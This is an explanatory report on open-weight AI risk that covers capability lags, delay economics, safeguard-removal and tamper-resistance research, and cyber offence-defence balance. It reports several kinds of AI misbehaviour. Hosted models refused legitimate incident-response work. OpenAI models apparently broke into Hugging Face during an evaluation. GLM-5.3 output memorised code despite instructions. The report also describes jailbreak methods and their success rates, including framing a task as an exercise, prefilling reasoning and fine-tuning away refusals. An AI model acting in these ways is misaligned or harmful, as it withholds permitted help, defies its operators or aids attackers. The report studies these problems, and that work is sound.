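The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had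 released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks have no defenders.

AISI also found that the open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Any estimate of marginal risk should include price, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with a cheap model.

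AISI tested only cyber skills and warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports that caution because it gives different lags for the model's general and cyber abilities. The table adds figures from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, which covers a study by Lyptus Research.

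| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

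CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than in general ability, while Epoch's two estimates suggest the reverse. The estimates are based on different tests and cover different months, so it's hard to say which lag is shorter. "A few months" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and none of the estimates covers biology.

### Closed models as an early warning

A steady lag would let governments and companies forecast what open models will be able to do. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill in April and open models trail by four to seven months, an open model with the same skill should appear between August and November. Governments and companies would have until then to prepare.

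In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete software attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, with the weights to follow two weeks later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on one test of attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

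These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing. Barry's broader index shows a less dramatic result. If his six-to-seven-month lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model is level with the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. An open model can catch up on one dangerous skill while still trailing on most others, so a forecast has to specify which skill it covers.

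The warning can also fail. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's high general rankings didn't carry over to cyber tests. And if a closed lab keeps its best model secret, or nobody tests it for the relevant skill, outsiders may first learn of a danger from an open release.

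### Acting early or waiting

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so people who want early action argue that holding a model back while the danger is uncertain leaves developers free to release it later or keep withholding it.

People who want to wait reply that rules are also hard to undo. A new law creates an office to enforce it and may benefit established companies, and both tend to resist repeal. Startups that close because of the law won't reopen when it ends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty, but it doesn't estimate either risk. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a US ban would make the safety problem worse, because Chinese models would spread further and Washington would have less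 influence over how developers protect their models.

The comparison between weights and laws has limits. Legislators can write an expiry date into a law, but nobody can do that for a downloaded file. However, a bad law can affect hundreds of releases before it expires, compared with one model for a bad release.

A restriction can reasonably be called premature if waiting would produce better evidence, do little harm, and leave the government enough time to act on that evidence. People disagree mostly about whether there would be enough time, and the answer depends on the danger in question.

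The most developed argument for waiting is Scott Alexander's August 2026 post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander worries about AI catastrophe and doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. But he argues that the public resists measures to prevent a disaster, then demands action, often too much, after a first small one. He concludes that safety advocates should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for that first "foreshock" would be too late.

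He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win, and preparing might take years. He is less worried about a takeover by open models in particular, since closed models are about six months ahead and, if they are safe, could help people prepare. Hacking doesn't meet the test. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would react long before the internet collapsed.

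Bioterrorism is the hard case. Alexander points out that the median non-state bioterrorist attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks a single AI-assisted attack with two deaths would be enough for a government to ban everything.

Alexander acknowledges the best objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a large attack may become possible before any small one happens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is one serious attempt every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in those two years is e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 67%. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. If it makes them four times as frequent,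 the chance of no warning falls to about 20%, which is still high for a danger on this scale. He also thinks that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to make them act.

Two further problems weaken his case. Someone who plans an attack with a model on a private computer leaves no logs with the developer, so investigators may never learn that AI helped. And a ban imposed after the first attack leaves the model used in that attack in circulation. The ban helps only if that model is much less dangerous than the models the ban would stop, so his argument depends on danger growing gradually.

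Alexander's argument is also mainly advice to campaigners. He thinks that fighting for early restrictions would use up all their political capital and still fail. A government that could act without losing much political support wouldn't have that reason to wait. His case is fairly convincing for cybercrime, where harm tends to come in many separate, noticeable incidents. It is much weaker for a pandemic, because the first successful attack could itself be catastrophic.

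### What a delay of four months is worth

A restriction in one country may only delay access until a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent model. Suppose an American company has built the best open-weight model in the world and the government forbids it to publish the weights. Four months later a foreign company releases one that is just as good. If everything after that is the same as it would have been anyway, the value of the restriction is

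4 × (h − b)

where h is the harm avoided per month and b is the benefit lost per month. A longer delay makes the result larger, but it can't turn a loss into a gain.

Let b be $100 million, again an invented figure. Suppose there is a 95% chance that misuse costs $20 million a month and a 5% chance that it costs $1 billion a month. The expected harm is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = $69 million a month, so the restriction loses 4 × 31 = $124 million. If the chance of the bad case is 10%, the expected harm rises to $118 million a month and the restriction gains $72 million. The break-even point is just over 8%. Two officials who agree on everything else could reach opposite decisions if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 10%, and today's evidence is hardly enough to distinguish between those estimates.

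The table keeps the chance at 5% and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of the restriction |
|---|---|
| No change | −$124 million |
| A hosted version still provides half the benefit, without adding misuse | +$76 million |
| Defenders use the delay to fix flaws, which cuts later harm by $15 million a month for a year | +$56 million |
| Customers move to the foreign model and stay, which costs $10 million a month for a year | −$244 million |
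| An equivalent foreign model is already available | $0 |

The last row is close to the actual position of the United States in December 2026. With Moonshot's K3.1 Pro already available, an order against a somewhat weaker American model such as Amazon's Ergo would delay very little. The example fits better if an American lab wants to release an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed models. Judging by the measured lags, an order would then cause a delay of perhaps four to seven months.

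Suppose, with the same numbers, that no foreign equivalent is coming and that four months of testing would reveal whether the model is the harmless or the dangerous kind. Over five years, publishing at once is worth 60 × (100 − 69) = $1.86 billion on average. Testing first and publishing only the harmless kind is worth 0.95 × 56 × (100 − 20) = about $4.26 billion, because it avoids a 5% chance of an expensive mistake that nobody could undo. But if a foreign company will publish in month four regardless, testing can't prevent the release, and the delay loses $124 million unless people use it to prepare. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for a country to hold back a model when it controls whether the capability spreads, but a much weaker one otherwise.

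A short delay can be worthwhile even then, because it costs little. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, Axios reported. Using the figures above, a half-month delay has a net cost of about $15 million, which even a small lasting improvement in safety would outweigh. It's doubtful that Z.ai achieved one, since Fasano and colleagues later got past the released model's safeguards with simple techniques.

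## Removing the safeguards of downloaded models, and training meant to prevent it

The only safeguards that come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights, which in most models consist of refusing dangerous requests.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers add refusals late in training, after the model has learned biology, chemistry and programming from an enormous body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of dangerous requests answered with refusals, until a refusal becomes the most probable answer to such requests. This changes how the model responds but removes little of what it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath.

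Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to answer requests it was trained to refuse. This takes far less data and computing power than teaching it virology or hacking, which they don't have to do. Some attacks leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the model's internal signals while it runs.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably such attacks work. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than about 8 billion weights. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched 40 combinations of settings, as a determined attacker might. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers.

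An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the results can mislead. One Qwen model became very compliant with harmful requests under the most aggressive fine-tuning, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers might have been useless.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. In a few preliminary tests, larger models resisted tampering no better. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after training on 64 examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. These scores show that tampering gets models to give detailed answers, but not that the answers would work in a laboratory or against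 a real network.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, with very little loss of ability. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

The computing needed to remove safeguards costs little. O'Brien and colleagues ran a much heavier attack, meant to teach a model dangerous material as well as stop it from refusing requests, in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs roughly $100. Their model had 6.9 billion weights, and the same attack on a model with trillions would need many more processors.

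A developer can remove its model's refusals before an attacker does, to see what the model will do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were testing this rigorously. OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss to look for the worst case, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Outside checks can come too late to affect a release. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2 the month after it came out.

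### Training a model to resist tampering

If fine-tuning removes safeguards, a developer can try to train a model on which such fine-tuning fails. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It works in a loop:

1. The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses the model's knowledge of biological weapons.
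2. The training program simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps on the forbidden material.
3. It measures how far the attack succeeded, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well.
4. It also adjusts them to preserve ordinary abilities, and repeats the process with other simulated attacks, 750 times in the main experiments.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

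λ₁ · E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_tamper is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model has kept its ordinary abilities. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each of these two terms counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues got better results with an L_tamper that trained the attacked model to be uncertain, spreading its probability widely over the possible next tokens, than with one that maximized the attacker's prediction error. Maximizing the error disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and then the attacker recovered.

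They tested TAR on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The results after tampering are averages over 24 to 26 attacks.

| Subject | Unprotected model | Best alternative, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
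|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR protected models much better than any earlier method, but it lowered their general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attackers still got harmful answers 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model.

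Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. By then, TAR's developers claimed it could resist as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also examined RepNoise, a defence meant to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. Using RepNoise's published model, code and data, they changed only the order of the training examples between runs. At two of the training speeds they tried, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR also failed when they reran its original attacks with different random seeds. Changing the fine-tuning software or the wording of the test prompts could affect the results just as drastically.

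This is a serious problem for the averages in the table, because an attacker with a private copy can try as often as they like and keep the best result. The defence is therefore only as good as its worst run. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are certified. One common rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They want developers of AI safeguards to make similarly narrow claims, and they accept that such defences may still make attacks harder.

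Defences are not much better in 2026. Hossain and colleagues applied seven, including TAR, to three models, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. In their tests, the hardened model that TAR's developers had published scored 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original model, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

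The defences did better against deliberately weak attacks, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences of this kind might therefore be useful against accidents, or in a hosted fine-tuning service where the developer limits what customers can do, but they are a minor obstacle to someone who has the weights and a few days to work on them.

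### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and similar methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats.

The researchers filtered the documents in two stages. A program searched each document for a list of biological keywords, which let more than 90% of documents through using almost no computing power. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then selected which of the rest to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, around 8% to 9% of documents.

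The standard set of biothreat questions has four possible answers each, and always choosing the longest gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they showed the model no list of options and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

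The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous material.

Filtering training data does not help if the user supplies the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. But every defence the researchers tried failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

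O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right papers could read them without a model's help. This is a fair point about a small model that picks an answer out of a paragraph, but less reassuring about a large one that can search the web, compare dozens of papers and explain them to a novice.

The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning are also a small amount, about 0.05% of those used to train the models, and the researchers say that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for very little money. They expect getting the training material to be harder. The collection they used for their attacks is part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and it covers fairly harmless substitutes for the truly dangerous information. A collection of the dangerous information itself would probably be harder to assemble, though one group could do the work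 and share it with others.

They also tried adding false information about biological threats, hoping to make the models even harder to attack. This had no clear benefit, and further training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Separating dangerous knowledge so that it can be left out

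Filtering also takes the knowledge away from developers' trusted customers. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need the virology that a developer would rather not publish. The developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but each training run for a frontier model is extremely expensive.

In his July statement, Amodei called recent research on modular training a promising way to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio confirms in its *GRAM momentum edition* that he meant a method it developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

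The researchers add a few small blocks of weights, called modules, to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next token. The program always updates the module but sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged (half the time in the main experiment), so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a module at random so that the general weights learn to work with or without it. To remove a subject, the developer deletes its module.

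Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, where they could remove topics such as alien encounters from a model. They gave each model a score, where 0.6 means that it predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With the module for alien encounters in place and the one for deadlines removed, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model trained without stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them. Both scores for deadlines are well above zero because much of what helps a model predict one kind of story also helps with others.

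The researchers then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A single training run produced five versions that performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computation. GRAM also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better), because unlabelled virology text still went mostly into the virology module. This could be an advantage, since nobody can label billions of documents perfectly.

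The evidence on tampering is much more limited. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this attack well, but Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more tokens to recover some of the knowledge.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and found that larger models fell further behind the ordinary version on a removed subject. In absolute terms, though, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and the researchers don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

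In most leading open-weight models, a component called a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks of weights, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) uses this design to remove hazardous knowledge before release. The developer trains the router to send hazardous material to particular experts, keeps doing so while training the model to be an assistant, and removes those experts before publishing the weights. According to the study, the hazardous knowledge does not return to the rest of the model during the assistant training. The developer can keep the complete model for authorised users.

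GRAM may not be necessary for a simple open release. Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a model on filtered data and then adding the sensitive subjects through small LoRA corrections. A developer could publish the filtered model and keep the corrections private. GRAM worked better when they combined several subjects or when labels were missing.

### What these methods could protect

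Filtering and modular training seem most useful against dangers that depend on specific, rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their method works because such scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model trained without the few thousand papers that explain how to alter a virus can't easily infer their contents from the rest of biology. But nobody has shown how much of the danger filtering would remove, because the tests use questions about harmless substitutes.

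Hacking skill is harder to separate from general programming skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does, notice where it could go wrong and test the idea, as programmers do when they fix bugs. A developer could filter manuals on attack techniques out of the training data and still end up with a model that can work out many of those techniques. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is some evidence of this, since by the company's own figures it kept most of its hacking skill after training without cybersecurity data.

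Roland and colleagues acknowledge that wanted and unwanted abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily. Their cybersecurity result doesn't resolve this question, because they trained that module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. A model can get worse at that task without getting much worse at hacking.

Filtering also seems to do little to reduce a model's tendency to cause harm. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or obeying a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. For the same reason, filtering out biology papers would not address the alignment problems that Amodei wants developers to test for.

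### Whether openness helps people develop safeguards

The signatories of the July letter argue that open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. Research on tampering partly supports this argument. Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR on a model that Meta had released, and Qi and colleagues could expose its flaws because the hardened version was also public. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of all 21 models they attacked. Without open models, people outside the large laboratories would know much less about how badly these safeguards fail.

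Developers can't add better safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, and researchers can't build the most promising protections with access to finished weights alone. Filtering and modular training have to start before a model learns the dangerous material, so researchers need training data, code and enough computing power to train from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained models this way on public datasets and released them for others to study. Most open-weight developers don't publish what outsiders would need to repeat such work on their models.

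Most of the experiments in this research used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so a restriction that covered only the most capable releases would not prevent such work. It could still slow later research, because nobody knows whether the methods work in models hundreds of times larger. Outside researchers can find out only if a developer publishes such a model or gives them supervised access to its weights.

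Amodei is therefore right that openness does not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. His suggestion that the opposite is at least as likely has less support, since public models have helped researchers find out which safeguards fail. It is harder to make a safeguard last once other people control the weights. Hedlin wants the US government to pay developers for open-weight models that meet safety criteria, and to share methods for building them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The plan could help with biological knowledge if filtering works at full scale, but no comparable method exists yet for hacking.

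## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

A released model reaches security teams and criminals at the same time, and because its safeguards are easy to remove, both get much the same tool. Amodei and the signatories of the July letter disagree about whether this improves security. Which side is right depends on what is under attack and how fast people can repair it.

### When equal access favours defence

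Researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how this balance changes when both sides put more effort into a conflict. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker when overall effort is low and the defender when it is high.

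In software, more searching for flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed. When both sides search a little, each finds a few flaws, seldom the same ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. When both search very thoroughly, they find nearly every flaw, and the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds.

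A stripped-down version of the argument makes this easier to see. Suppose a program has n flaws, each side has the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes everything it finds before the attacker strikes. The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))ⁿ

For a program with ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
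|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

A model that raises both sides' chance of finding a given flaw from 10% to 50% makes this program less safe. If a later model raises both from 50% to 99%, the program becomes much safer, although access is equal in both cases. The formula treats the two searches as independent, but if both sides used the same model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender.

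Who searches first also matters. If defenders get the better model early and find 90% of the flaws, and attackers later find 50%, the attackers' chance of success falls to 40%, compared with 94% if both sides had found 50%.

The defender's advantage also depends on how fast fixes spread, because customers may take months to install a fix after it is published. If u is the chance that a particular computer has installed a particular fix when the attack comes, the term p(1 − p) becomes p(1 − pu). If both sides find 99% of the flaws but u is 90%, the attacker's chance is 68%, compared with 9% when every computer has every fix. If u is 50% or less, the attacker's chance rises whenever p rises, so better models never start to favour the defender.

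*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only if companies invest in defence. If a company spends nothing on defence, a better model helps its attackers but not the company. The result also varies between technologies. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker as investment grows.

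### The case that defenders need comparable models

A respectable argument supports the signatories' comparison with open-source software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of a flaw can change the code. Armies, by contrast, keep the locations of their landmines secret because they have little to learn from outsiders.

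The signatories also have a point that unequal access can favor attackers. In the example above, if attackers find 50% of the flaws and defenders find only 10%, attackers have a more than 99% chance of having a usable one. The worst outcome would be a rule that kept good models from defenders but not from attackers. But the signatories assume that attackers already have advanced AI. Releasing a model more capable than any that attackers can yet get might give them that capability.

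The best-known case of defenders relying on an open model comes from Hugging Face, which signed the letter. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in.

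To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, and say they finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company.

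The company's first account did not name the models that refused, but a later Hugging Face report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the attack was carried out by a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI (2026) describes the break-in as a security incident during a model evaluation. Closed models therefore carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help investigate it, and an open Chinese model was used for the investigation.

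This is good evidence that an open model can help defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had already detected, and the model was good enough even though CAISI put it about four months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

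Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The guardrails had failed to distinguish a victim from an attacker, and a closed developer could address that by vetting security teams in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using the models most capable of building attacks. But a company dealing with a break-in may not have registered, and may not want to send stolen passwords to another company's servers. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before a break-in.

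David Sacks wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", SiliconANGLE reported on 20 July. He also mentioned a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody outside Moonshot could download K3 at that point, so the developer must have used a hosted version. The example is therefore relevant to how often American companies' models should refuse security work, not to whether anyone should publish weights.

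### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Two months after the letter, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed evidence on the other side. They tested whether Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks and how well its safeguards held. They compared it mainly with Claude Mythos Preview.

On attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, the two models' success rates were so close that chance could explain the gap. A second, internal test used open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and counted an attack as successful if it took over a program's control flow, letting the attacker decide which instructions ran next. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

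These numbers are too small to be strong evidence that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold that GLM-5.2 had not. If two models were equally good, a split of at least four to zero would occur about one time in eight.

The sessions with human researchers are more worrying. Kumari reports that in one session GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. In another test, they gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. It produced a working chain of attacks after eight hours of computation and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

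Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the method. According to ITmedia, pretending that the task was a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, so that it appeared to have already judged the request safe, worked 92% of the time. The 100% rate was for a copy that the researchers had altered, using about $4,400 of computing, to weaken its refusals. This copy did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few percent on some cyber tests. Fasano and colleagues report that none of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

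Someone attacking Claude through Anthropic's service can't rewrite its weights, so the 100% result shows the effect of open release itself. The 64% result depends more on how well Z.ai trained the model to refuse. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had also built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone running their own copy can leave those out.

The tests took place in isolated environments, where no security team was trying to stop the attack. They measured what GLM-5.3 could do for an attacker, not how many flaws defenders could find and fix with the same model. Fasano and colleagues concede that defenders can benefit too, but conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. That conclusion concerns only attackers, and judging whether wide access helps them more than defenders would require measuring the benefit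 to both.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory safety testing that a model like GLM-5.3 might fail. Its researchers designed one of the two benchmarks and chose which rival to examine. These are reasons to seek outside confirmation before relying on the figures.

### What outside testers found

CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, provides some confirmation. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and about four months behind leading American systems. That gap is consistent with Anthropic's result, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It also fits UK AISI's estimate for earlier open models.

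In October, the security firm Irregular tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could plan an attack on a simulated network and carry it through several stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the 13 scenarios, which were based partly on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three it got into internal services, built new routes through the network when one was blocked, and coordinated work on several machines. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in another assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

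In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it see what had changed. A model that finds flaws this way may do much worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. Irregular saw closed models do the same thing, so the problem affects comparisons between open and closed models less than it affects claims about how skilled any one model is. Memory also can't fully explain the flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with GLM-5.3, because nobody had known about those before.

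The model repeatedly output memorised code even though Irregular had told it not to. This matters to defenders as well as attackers, because a security team that lets a model work on its live systems needs it to stay within the limits the team sets. Irregular advises organisations to test this before giving such a model more access.

Together, the tests support Anthropic's main technical claim that an open-weight model can now build serious attacks. They do not show whether releasing the model has made software less safe, which depends on how many flaws defenders find with it and how quickly their fixes reach users.

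### Why biology may be different

Amodei fears that an attacker could make a pandemic virus much faster than anyone could defend against it. In his Anthropic statement, he suggests that the attacker might need only widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of how long even a fast defence takes.

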